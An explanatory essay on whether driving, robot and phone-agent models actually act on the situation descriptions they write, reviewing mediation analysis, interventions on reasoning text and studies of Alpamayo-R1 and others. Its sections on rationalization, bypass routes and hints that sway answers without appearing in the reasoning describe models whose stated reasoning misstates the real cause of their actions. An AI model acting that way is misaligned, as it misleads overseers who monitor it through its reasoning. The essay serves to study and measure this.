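# Testing whether an autonomous agent's stated picture of its situation drives its actions

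## What a stated situation picture is and how it can come apart from the action

Some autonomous agents describe their surroundings in words or symbols before they act. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving model that writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow ...", and the car slows down. The sentence is a situation picture, or the agent's explicit account of its surroundings and circumstances. It may be a cause of the braking, or the model may have produced it alongside braking that had other causes, and the sentence reads the same either way.

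The sentence contains two claims. The first is that the action follows the picture, meaning the car slows because of what the model wrote and would have kept its speed if the model had written that the road was clear. The second is that the picture is right about the cause, meaning a pedestrian is there and is why the car slows. Either claim can be true without the other, though a passenger would probably hear them as one.

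The pedestrian might cause both the sentence and the braking through separate routes inside the model. The sentence would then name the right cause, but the car would brake just the same without it. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write "pedestrian" wherever crosswalk stripes appear, and the part that plans the path may act on that text. The stated picture would then drive the action but name the wrong cause. The picture can also fail on both counts, for instance if the car brakes because the vehicle in front showed its brake lights, and the remark about the pedestrian is true but irrelevant to the braking. A log of the drive would look identical in all three cases.

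That is a problem for anyone who relies on the log. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the company's Alpamayo driving models, advertises a written causal explanation that makes decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". In the brake-light case, an engineer who trusted the explanation when investigating a collision would try to improve pedestrian detection and leave the actual fault unfixed.

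### Vocabulary and origins

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and text and output motion. A driving model outputs a trajectory, the series of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. A model that controls a robot arm outputs a series of small movements of the arm and gripper. Many VLAs first write some text, called a chain of thought, before they output the motion. The term comes from research on language models, where writing out intermediate steps often improves the final answer.

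A chain of thought that describes the scene is a situation picture. The shortest are about a sentence long. Alpamayo-1.5, one of NVIDIA's driving models, writes lines such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". AutoVLA, a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, learned from longer assessments that describe the scene, identify the important objects, predict what other road users will do and then choose an action. ORION, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi EV, produces a question-and-answer transcript about the scene and the right manoeuvre. Agents that operate software also write situation pictures, but these tend to describe the agent's circumstances, such as whether the task looks like a test, more than its surroundings.

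A picture can also consist of symbols. A scene graph represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. The crosswalk example has three nodes (pedestrian, crosswalk, car) and two edges ("entering", from pedestrian to crosswalk, and "ahead of", from crosswalk to car). A program can look up or delete one edge without changing anything else. Prose can't be edited this cleanly, because changing a sentence's meaning also changes its wording, and a model may react to the wording.

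Researchers studied whether people's stated reasons are their real ones before they studied this in autonomous agents. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the process behind a choice and instead report a cause that would seem reasonable to an onlooker. Such a report can still be correct if that cause happens to be the actual one.

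In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim and colleagues trained one network to control a car and another to write explanations of what it did. In their "introspective" version, they aligned the explainer's attention with the controller's so that the text would refer to the parts of the image that had influenced the driving. In the other version, the explainer knew what the controller had done but could look anywhere in the image for a reason, and they called its output "rationalizations." Even the introspective text could at best name the real cause of an action, because it was never fed into the controller and so could not affect the driving. Newer vision-language-action models (VLAs) write the text before acting, which is why people now read it as both naming the cause of the action and helping to cause it.

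*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, supplied the terms that most later work uses. A statement is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. In these terms, a rationalization is a plausible statement that accompanies an action without having caused it. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's ratings of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness, because the raters do not know what happened inside the model. They also warned against assuming that a system is interpretable just because its designers meant it to be, and they preferred to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, a framework from Uber for testing driving models, conclude from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that judging faithfulness requires intervention,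 which means changing something by hand and observing what happens to the action.

### Why a picture can help without being faithful

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that drives better when it writes out its reasoning isn't necessarily using that reasoning. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the action, and they treat the two as separate scales, each running from low to high.

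NVIDIA's results in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) show how far a performance gain counts as evidence that a model's stated picture drives its actions. The researchers compared three versions of a small driving model on difficult scenes. They measured displacement error, the average distance between matching points on the recorded trajectory and the closest of six that the model proposed. Over six seconds, the error was 0.994 metres for the version that output only a trajectory, 0.928 metres for the version that first named the manoeuvres, and 0.868 metres for the version that first wrote a full causal explanation.

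The explanation helped by about 12 per cent. This may be because training on explanations teaches a network which objects matter on a road, and that knowledge stays in its weights whether or not the planner reads the text at run time. Writing the text also adds computation between image and action, which could help whatever the words are. The words may also matter only in part. About half of the improvement came with the names of the manoeuvres alone, so "slow down" may influence the car's actions while "because of the pedestrian" has no effect. NVIDIA did not design the comparison to rule out any of these possibilities, and it cannot do so.

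The origin of the training text is a further reason for doubt. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger model to write the training explanations for recorded drives, about 45,600 samples from one dataset and 7,200 from another. The larger model was given the driver's actual action as a hint and wrote an explanation leading up to it. The hint reduced nonsense, but it also meant that the conclusion of each explanation was fixed before the explanation was written.

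NVIDIA's procedure for Alpamayo-R1 is more careful. Human and AI labellers first pick out possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, then use the following six seconds to establish what the driver did. An explanation therefore should not cite an event that happened after the decision. But the labeller is still guessing at the driver's reasons. A model trained on such data learns to write what a competent onlooker would say about the drive, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when asked to explain their own behaviour.

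When the finished model drives, it produces the text before the trajectory, and the planner may well use that text, so the text need not be a rationalization. But training by imitation does not guarantee that the planner will use it. *Alpamayo-R1* notes that supervised training, in which the model copies example texts and trajectories, does not explicitly enforce agreement between the two, so they can contradict each other. To address this, NVIDIA's researchers added a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its text and trajectory match.

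Foutter and colleagues point out that agreement between the stated picture and the action is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model can write text that fits the scene, is coherent and matches the action, yet still compute the action by a bypass, meaning any route from observation to action that does not pass through the picture. Ordinary benchmarks are even less informative about faithfulness. Manalu and colleagues observe that these benchmarks compare the text with reference answers and the trajectory with a recorded drive, so a model can do well on both comparisons even if its text and trajectory are unconnected.

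### How the text reaches the action in five models

How easily a model can bypass its own text depends partly on how its designers connected the text to the action. The same few models recur in the research, and they connect the two in quite different ways.

Alpamayo-R1 has two parts. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes an explanation, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. A separate trajectory decoder then refines random noise, in ten steps by default, into accelerations and curvatures for 64 points a tenth of a second apart. At every step, the decoder can attend to the vision-language model's stored internal values for the images, the motion and the text, but the design does not require it to give the text any weight. During training, NVIDIA also stopped the decoder's errors from flowing back into the vision-language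 model, so training the decoder did not change how that model represented the scene or the text.

**Alpamayo-1.5** keeps this design. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) introduced it in March 2026 with a newer vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and with reinforcement learning after the supervised stage. NVIDIA had renamed Alpamayo-R1 "Alpamayo 1" in January 2026. The Alpamayo-R1 paper describes reinforcement learning, but according to Manalu and colleagues, the released version had supervised training only. They treat that last stage of training as the only difference between the two models. This seems too simple, because the vision-language model also changed and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the newer model had more training data. If Alpamayo-1.5 follows its text more closely than Alpamayo-R1, reinforcement learning is a likely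 reason but not the only possible one. A larger successor with the same two-part structure, Alpamayo 2 Super, has been available since August 2026, but both research groups tested the older pair.

**AutoVLA** uses one network to write its reasoning and then its action tokens in a single stream of output. It picks each action token from a list of 2,048 short movements, each a small change in position and heading. Each choice can depend on everything earlier in the stream, including the images, the navigation instruction, the car's speed and past actions, and the reasoning. AutoVLA also has a fast mode for simple situations, in which it writes a fixed phrase stating that no reasoning is necessary, followed by the action tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained the same weights for both modes. The model has therefore learned to choose actions from images without a situation picture, and it could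 in principle still do so when it writes one.

In *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the language model works through its questions and answers, then produces one special planning token. A separate planner turns the internal vector behind that token into a trajectory, without receiving the words. The content of the answers can influence the vector because the model computes it after them. But the vector also draws directly on the images and on a memory of earlier frames, and nothing in the design separates what came from the answers from what came from the cameras. A change to the answers could alter the vector for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

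OpenVLA controls robot arms without writing any reasoning. *OpenVLA: An Open-Source Vision-Language-Action Model* describes a visual encoder that feeds a language model of seven billion parameters, whose output tokens are decoded directly into robot movements. Researchers therefore have no statement to edit or compare with the action. If OpenVLA has anything like a picture of its situation, they have to look for it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

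Another driving system, OmniDrive, is at the far end of the range. Manalu and colleagues considered it for their experiments but left it out because the part that predicts its trajectory does not receive the reasoning. Fu and colleagues, however, describe OmniDrive as a system whose language model writes the trajectory out as text. The project includes two designs, which may explain the disagreement. With a separate trajectory head like the one Manalu and colleagues describe, rewriting the explanation cannot change the car's path, and any match between the explanation and the manoeuvre comes from the images and training they share.

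## What it would take to show that the picture is used

When a separate trajectory head never receives the text, the design alone settles whether the action depends on the picture. The other models that write pictures leave the question open. Let o be the observation (camera images, speed, instructions), z the situation picture and a the action. A model that writes first and acts second produces a particular picture and action with probability

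p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o)

Here p(z | o) is the probability of writing picture z after observation o, and p(a | z, o) is the probability of action a given both. The observation appears in both terms, so it can influence the action through the picture (o → z → a) or directly, through the bypass (o → a). p(a | z, o) would equal p(a | o) if the model ignored its picture, and p(a | z) if it had no bypass. The equation holds in either case, so the fact that a model writes its picture before acting doesn't show whether it uses the picture.

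If a model chooses its action before it writes its picture of the situation, the written picture cannot influence that choice. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained driving models at the carmaker Li Auto in both orders, "think-then-act" and "decide-then-explain". The models chose directions in underground car parks and were scored by F1, which combines missed and mistaken decisions. The model that decided first scored 74.50 per cent, the one that wrote first scored 72.14, and one trained without any explanations scored 73.49. Training on explanations therefore helped the model that decided first a little, even though it had not yet written any when it chose. This effect of training was one possible reason for Alpamayo-R1's improvement, and it is the only one of those reasons that can explain the gain here.

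### Two agents that look alike

Consider two hypothetical agents approaching a crosswalk. Each writes "pedestrian" or "clear" and then either brakes or keeps going, with these probabilities of braking:

| Crosswalk | Written picture | Agent A brakes | Agent B brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | "pedestrian" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian present | "clear" | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Pedestrian absent | "pedestrian" | 0.20 | 0.90 |
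| Pedestrian absent | "clear" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the picture is always accurate, only the top and bottom rows occur and the agents behave identically, so watching them drive would never distinguish them. But if an experimenter changes the text to "clear" while a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, Agent A's probability of braking falls by 0.10 and Agent B's by 0.85. Agent A's braking therefore depends mostly on the images, and Agent B's mostly on what it wrote.

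The difference matters to anyone who supervises the agents through their text. If a monitor noticed that Agent B's text overlooked a pedestrian, it could correct the text and the car would nearly always brake. The same correction would have little effect on Agent A, which would probably have braked anyway.

The agents' own mistakes are not enough to show whether they use the picture, because whatever causes a mistake can also affect the action. If each agent overlooked one pedestrian in ten when writing, and the cause affected only the writing, A would brake for 94 per cent of pedestrians and B for 86.5 per cent. But fog that hides a pedestrian from the part of the model that writes may also hide the pedestrian from the part that plans. Agent A would then write "clear" and fail to brake, just like Agent B, although the text had little effect on its action. Setting the picture by hand avoids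 this problem because the images stay the same.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. Here, the picture is the mediator, the variable that may carry the observation's influence to the action. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives definitions that work even when the effects along different routes do not add up.

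Let brake(o, z) be the probability that the agent brakes given observation o and stated picture z. Let o₁ be a crosswalk with a pedestrian and o₀ an empty one, and let z₁ and z₀ be the pictures the agent would write in each case. For an accurate agent, z₁ is "pedestrian" and z₀ is "clear".

- **Total effect:** brake(o₁, z₁) − brake(o₀, z₀). This is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for both agents.
- **Natural direct effect:** brake(o₁, z₀) − brake(o₀, z₀). The pedestrian appears, but the picture stays as it would have been on an empty road. This is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 for Agent A and 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 for Agent B.
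- **Natural indirect effect:** brake(o₀, z₁) − brake(o₀, z₀). The road stays empty, but the agent receives the picture it would have written for a pedestrian. This is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 for Agent A and 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for Agent B.

The effects are "natural" because the picture takes a value the agent itself would have produced. An experimenter can also fix the picture at an arbitrary value and vary only the observation, which gives a controlled direct effect. For Agent A this is 0.80 with the picture fixed at "clear" and 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 with it fixed at "pedestrian". Indirect effects have no controlled version, because fixing the picture blocks the route through it, and no other variable can be fixed to block the direct route.

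Pearl avoided this problem by setting the mediator to the value it would have had under the other condition. In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may also affect their recovery. To find the drug's indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have used if they had taken the drug. This is rarely possible with people, since the same patient would have to go through both conditions. It is much easier with a model, which can process the same images twice with different text.

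For Agent A, the direct and indirect effects sum to 0.95, but the total effect is 0.90. They differ because the picture shifts braking by 0.15 on an empty road but by only 0.10 when a pedestrian is present. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Starting with a pedestrian present and changing only the picture to "clear" alters Agent A's braking by −0.10, and 0.80 − (−0.10) = 0.90. The share of A's response that passes through the picture therefore depends on how a study changes the text. Removing real hazards would give 11 per cent, and inserting imaginary ones would give 17 per cent.

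*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied this analysis to language models, with the chain of thought as the mediator between a problem and its answer. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment of the same form on a robot policy called DeepThinkVLA. The researchers gave the policy a corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it writes when the instruction is clean. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. The policy still received the corrupted instruction, so the recovery must have come through the reasoning text.

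### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues set a much stricter standard than a large indirect effect. They divide a driving model's text into a scene description (z₁), a justification for the move (z₂) and a named manoeuvre such as "turn right" (z₃). (The subscripts now number the parts of one text.) In a faithful model, they propose, these form a chain:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

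Each item depends only on the one before it. They call a model *mechanistically faithful* if overwriting any part of the text changes the action exactly as this chain implies, with no other influence from the observation or from earlier parts. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to plan a right turn, even though the images still favour staying in the lane. For a picture with only one part, the condition is

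p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the picture to z′ by hand. Once the picture is fixed, the observation must make no further difference.

Neither hypothetical agent meets this condition. Agent B comes close, but with the picture fixed, a real pedestrian still raises its braking by 0.05. A driving model that writes a short sentence could not meet it either if it drives well. "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" does not specify where the lane edge is, so the planner has to get that from the images. A more useful standard for such models is whether the bypass also carries the facts given as reasons in the sentence, such as the presence of the truck.

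Testing for mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions on the text, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical to optimise directly in training. They therefore define *behavioural faithfulness*, which a judge can assess from ordinary outputs. The judge checks five pairs for consistency: observation and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. A pair scores 1 if it is consistent and 0 if not, and the product of the scores is 1 only if all five pass. (Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to make these judgements.)

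They then argue that every mechanistically faithful model must pass, provided that the judge never errs. The justification and the manoeuvre are neighbouring items, and the model generated the manoeuvre from the justification alone. The manoeuvre's content must therefore come from the justification, and the judge will find the two consistent. The justification and the trajectory are not neighbours, but the justification can influence the trajectory only through the manoeuvre between them, so the trajectory's content still traces back to the justification. The same reasoning covers all five pairs, so the product is always 1. A single real inconsistency would therefore show that a model is not mechanistically faithful.

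Even with a perfect judge, the proof holds only for models that describe the scene correctly and act on their own words as a reader would understand them. This is because it treats "generated from" as if it meant "consistent with", and the two can differ. A car that sped up whenever it wrote "slow down" would be taking its action entirely from the text, yet any reader would call the two inconsistent. A model might also report a pedestrian who isn't there and brake because of that report. It would satisfy the causal condition but fail the check of its description against the images. An inconsistency between text and trajectory is still a problem for a monitor, since it means either that the action did not come from the text or that the text does not have its usual meaning for the planner.

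An agent can pass every check without using its stated picture, because the images can affect its actions directly. This would happen if the agent always described the crosswalk correctly but braked exactly when the images contained a pedestrian, regardless of what it had written. The pedestrian would then have no indirect effect on braking through the stated picture.

### When the camera supplies the same fact

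Interventions can also mislead, especially when they have no effect. Suppose that Agent C brakes with probability 0.95 if either the images or its text contain a pedestrian, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Changing "pedestrian" to "clear" in the text when a pedestrian is present makes no difference, because the images are enough on their own. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that C ignores its text. But writing "pedestrian" when the road is empty raises the probability of braking from 0.05 to 0.95.

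In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) discusses this problem for the internal components of neural networks, using a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds that neither rock broke it. Mueller recommends disabling a component where it is active and also activating it where it is normally inactive. For a driving model, the equivalent is to delete real hazards from the text and also add false ones.

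Mueller also describes preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would produce it if the first were absent. An example would be a planner that searches the images for hazards only when the text mentions none. It would brake in the same situations as Agent C, but its braking for a correctly described pedestrian would come entirely from the text. Telling the two apart would require looking inside the network. By 2024, researchers had found preemption in language models, where some components take over when others are disabled. Nobody had found a clear case in a large language model of two components acting at once, each sufficient alone. Mueller thought that causes in these networks usually add to one another, so each has some measurable effect.

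*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) replaced the first step of a language agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 92 per cent of general-knowledge cases, 96 per cent of science cases and 20 per cent of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh takes the unchanged answers as proof that the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater", but redundancy undermines this conclusion. A model that has memorised the causes of global warming can still answer from memory when its written reasoning is corrupted. In mathematics, an intermediate result may exist only in the text, which would explain why the answers there changed much more often.

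Another weakness of the procedure is that the agent wrote new steps after the false one. Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and corrected course. Those written corrections may have restored the answer, in which case the text did influence it. The results also rest on only 30 audited reasoning traces. They show that the first step was often unnecessary, which is much weaker than showing that the reasoning as a whole had no influence.

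### The same action from different beliefs

An agent's picture is hard to infer from its actions because they also depend on its goals. A car may slow down before a crosswalk because it has detected a pedestrian, or because it has judged the road to be empty and is about to turn. Similarly, a car that writes "pedestrian entering the crosswalk" and keeps its speed may be ignoring that text, or may be using it but accepting a smaller safety margin than its passengers would like.

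People face the same ambiguity when they watch each other. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), the researchers asked people to explain an agent's choice of where to eat, without telling them what it liked or whether it knew that a noodle shop was closed. False beliefs and preferences were both common explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation does not settle such cases. Many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them fit the same behaviour, and the combination that people would consider reasonable is not close to being the simplest.

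One response is to define belief by how behaviour would change, as *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) does. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. By this standard, Agent A more or less believes that a pedestrian is present even when its text reads "clear", because it brakes with probability 0.85. Agent B in the same position acts as though the road were empty.

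The definition does not determine whether an agent believes a fact when that fact makes no difference to its action. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which attributes the definition to Ward and colleagues, notes that behaviour cannot reveal the agent's belief in such cases. For example, a car waiting at a red light stays still whether or not someone is crossing. A useful test therefore needs a situation where the fact should change the action, and it must keep the agent's goal fixed while the picture changes.

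It can be hard to keep the goal fixed, because many written pictures include it. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the robot received a corrupted version of the instruction that sets its task. The transplanted reasoning may therefore have helped by restoring the goal, while the robot's description of its surroundings contributed little. The researchers also found that corrupting the reasoning reduced performance most in tasks where language alone determined the goal. That would be expected if the robot could work out its task from the scene in the other cases, so the finding also suggests redundancy.

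### Use as a matter of degree

Even with good controls, the answer is seldom a plain yes or no. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions, then added a hint towards a different answer from the one the model had first given. They measured how much the hint influenced the model's answer through its written reasoning (the indirect effect) and how much it did so without going through that reasoning (the direct effect). When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three of the smaller models they tested, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. But the direct effect was clearly larger for one model on two of the three question sets, and the indirect effect was larger for another model, also on two.

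Most of the hint's influence bypassed the reasoning when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, but most of it went through the reasoning when black squares marked the suggested option. A text can therefore carry the influence of something it never mentions, so showing that an agent uses its picture does not show that the picture includes the real cause.

Lin and colleagues found a similar difference between two kinds of action. When they replaced their think-then-act model's text with the same passage in every scene, ending in "turn right", its navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. On another task, in which the model plotted a path towards a target, an unrelated passage raised the average displacement error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a further test showed a similar difference. Compared with meaningless padding of the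 same length, the model's own text made the correct navigation decision about six times as probable, but the correct path only about 9 per cent more probable.

The navigation result is also less informative about the picture of the surroundings than it first appears. In a follow-up, the researchers kept each scene description and reversed only the words giving the decision's direction, so the text might cite a left-turn sign as the reason to turn right. The score fell to 16.80 per cent, which they interpret as proof that the model follows its reasoning's conclusion rather than simply matching words. But a model that copied the last direction it had written would produce the same result. The test does show that the stated decision outweighed a scene description that still pointed the other way.

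Lin and colleagues' models also include a real counterpart to Agents A and B. They trained another version on an equal mixture of the two orders, then had it write before acting. It scored 71.71 per cent on navigation, almost the same as the model trained only to write first, which scored 72.14 per cent. But its text made the correct decision only about a third more probable than padding did, while the other model's text made it six times as probable.

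## Comparing what agents say with what they do

Comparing an agent's text with its actions is the easiest way to test its stated picture of its situation, because it needs only recorded outputs. The comparison shows how well someone could predict the agent's actions by reading its text, but it cannot show that the agent used the picture.

A researcher first extracts the situation and the stated action from the agent's text. "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" becomes "pedestrian present" and "decelerate". The researcher then labels the trajectory the same way, for instance as "decelerate" if the car's speed falls by more than a set amount. The score for agreement between reasoning and action is the share of outputs in which the two action labels match. Comparing "pedestrian present" with a record of what was on the road gives a separate score for agreement between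 reasoning and scene.

### How the scoring rules affect the result

Searching the text for keywords is the simplest way to read it, but can misread the stated decision. "No need to stop" contains the word "stop", and "Accelerate to maintain following distance to the lead vehicle" contains "maintain", although the car is about to change speed. Both phrases come from the example texts of Manalu and colleagues, who instead had a language model give each stated decision a speed label (stop, decelerate, keep speed or accelerate) and a direction label (left, straight or right). "Keep lane" would be hard to label even for a perfect reader, because it doesn't mention speed. The researcher has to decide whether to count it as a claim to hold the current speed, as a failure or as no claim at all.

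"Maintain speed" is ambiguous both in what an agent says and in how its trajectory is labelled. In text, it can mean holding a constant speed or just carrying on with the traffic. Trajectories often get this label when they meet no other rule. *MindDrive* (2025), which describes a driving model trained partly on such labels, calls a trajectory "slow down" only if the car loses more than about 40 per cent of its speed. A car that slows from 10 to 7 metres per second therefore gets a "maintain" label, although it has lost 30 per cent of its speed.

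One label for a whole trajectory also hides changes within it. A car that brakes for a pedestrian and then speeds up again may finish at its original speed, so a rule that compares the start with the end would miss the braking. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) avoids this by labelling time intervals, such as "keep speed" for the first 0.9 seconds and "accelerate" for the remaining 5.5.

Agreement can also be high by chance. Suppose a model writes "keep speed" in 80 per cent of scenes and keeps its speed in 80 per cent of scenes, with no connection between the two. If "change speed" is the only other label, text and action will still match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Pairing each text with a trajectory from a different scene would give a baseline.

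### The study of 300 Alpamayo-R1 outputs

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, applied this kind of test to Alpamayo-R1. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded driving scenes, changing only the random seed. They used keywords to find ten types of object and ten types of action in the text, then checked the objects against automatic labels of vehicles and people near the car. They checked the actions with numerical rules. A "stop" needed a final speed below 0.5 metres per second, and "decelerate" needed a fall in speed of more than 1.0. They give the second threshold in units of acceleration, but their formula compares it with a change in speed. By that formula, the car that slowed from 10 to 7 metres per second was decelerating.

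They report an overall fidelity of 42.5 per cent, which they describe as the text matching the scene less than half the time. But this figure is the average of a 35.3 per cent score for objects and a 49.6 per cent score for actions, and the action score measures how well the text matches the car's own trajectory rather than the scene.

The score for objects is also stricter than it sounds, because it penalises omissions. It divides the number of objects that the text correctly names by the number that are either named or relevant. If the relevant objects are a car ahead, a car alongside, crossing traffic and a pedestrian, a text that mentions only the car ahead scores 25 per cent, even if that car is the sole reason for braking. Alpamayo-R1 writes one sentence about the cause of its decision, so it will usually leave out relevant objects. It invented objects much less often, with 25 instances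 in 282 outputs.

The 94 "missed pedestrians" in the study also need careful interpretation. The study counted anyone within 30 metres in front of or behind the car, and within 15 metres to either side, as relevant, so the total may include people on the pavement and people the car had already passed. The text did not mention these pedestrians, but the model may still have detected them.

Mean consistency between reasoning and action alone was 48.3 per cent, and 53.3 per cent of outputs had low consistency. When the stated action was to stop, the trajectory met the stopping rule 62.1 per cent of the time. In the other cases, Mayumu and colleagues say, the car continued. The trajectory matched "decelerate" 69.0 per cent of the time and always matched "keep lane" and "nudge".

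These numbers are hard to reconcile. All four rates are higher than the mean, so other outputs must have scored much lower, and the paper does not identify them. It also counts only 78 mismatches, whereas 53.3 per cent of 300 outputs would be 160. Perhaps a text scored zero if it contained no recognised action, or an action without a rule. The mean would then partly measure gaps in the scoring system.

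The result for stopping is more informative, but it depends on how far ahead the model plans. Alpamayo-R1's trajectories last 6.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared needs about 7 seconds to stop, so it would still be moving at about 1 metre per second when the trajectory ended and would fail the test. Some of the 37.9 per cent may be cars that were braking as the text had announced.

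Mayumu and colleagues suggest that the trajectory decoder handles sideways movement better because it has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. They did not test this explanation, and it may not be right, because the decoder outputs accelerations directly. They also found that outputs with higher fidelity had smaller displacement errors, averaging 1.69 metres compared with 2.28. Crowded scenes could explain this, because they contain more objects to leave out and are harder to drive through.

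In 88 of the 100 scenes, the three repeated runs did not all produce the same explanation. This instability weakens another result. When the researchers blurred and partly covered the front camera images, text and trajectory both changed in 83.4 per cent of cases, which they classify as faithful. But the change in text is weak evidence that the model was using the obscured details, because a new random seed is usually enough to change the text.

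### Right and wrong reasoning in phone agents

Phone tasks usually have a reference action for each step, which lets researchers score the reasoning and the action separately. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for six models that operate phones by reading screenshots and tapping, typing or scrolling. At each step, a judge model read the agent's reasoning, the screenshot and any history, and predicted which action the reasoning implied. The researchers then compared both the implied action and the actual action with the reference.

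They tested each model on three benchmarks, making eighteen combinations. Two of these had quite different patterns (the top and bottom rows follow from the rates in the paper):

| Share of steps | GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI | AgentCPM-GUI-8B on AITZ |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right, action right | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Reasoning right, action wrong | 21.8% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning wrong, action right | 2.9% | 9.4% |
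| Reasoning wrong, action wrong | 17.2% | 20.2% |

Right reasoning with a wrong action was more common than the reverse in 14 of the 18 combinations. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning correct reasoning into an exact action. Where the reverse was more common, as with AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ, they suggest that the agents had learned shortcuts to actions during training, which would be a form of bypass.

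The cross-table does not directly measure whether the agents did what they said they would do. When both the reasoning and the action were wrong, the agent may have carried out its mistaken plan or done something else. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, stated and actual actions could therefore have matched in anywhere from 58 to 75 per cent of steps.

The judge's error rate was also about as large as the gaps it was meant to measure. Its verdicts matched the labels agreed by two human annotators in 77 to 94 per cent of cases, and in 79 and 77 per cent for the two combinations in the table. The researchers had removed cases that the annotators disputed or could not decide, which were probably harder for the judge too. Because the judge was given the screenshot, it may have found the right button even when the reasoning was vague. The judge was AgentCPM-GUI-8B, so when it assessed that agent, the same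 network wrote and interpreted the reasoning, which may partly explain the 3.5 per cent.

Strict matching creates some of the gaps between what an agent says and what it does. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for podcasts in a news app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner. It then pressed the phone's back key, which was the reference action. This counted as wrong reasoning with a right action, although the button and the key would normally both lead to the previous screen.

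Dong and colleagues report that gaps shrank as models grew, but that even a 72-billion-parameter model took the wrong action after correct reasoning in more than 10 per cent of steps. That is hard to reconcile with the rate of about 9 per cent they give for smaller models from the same family on the same benchmark. For driving, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) provides 150 annotated pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo-1.5. Researchers can use these pairs to check automatic judges before relying on them.

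### Knowing and doing

A model has a "knowing-doing gap" if it can work out what to do but does something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Gemma2 27B, a Google language model. The model repeatedly pressed one of several buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own average. The researchers told it to follow a standard rule called upper confidence bound. For each button, it had to add the average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks each time it presses that button, then press the button with the highest total. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so the rule requires trying every button early on.

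In 87 per cent of steps, the model's calculations gave the right button the highest total, but it often pressed another. Schmied and colleagues classify 21 per cent of actions as optimal and 58 per cent as greedy, meaning the model pressed the best button it had already tried. The paper is unclear about whether these are shares of all steps or only of those with correct calculations. Either way, when its calculation was correct, the model acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

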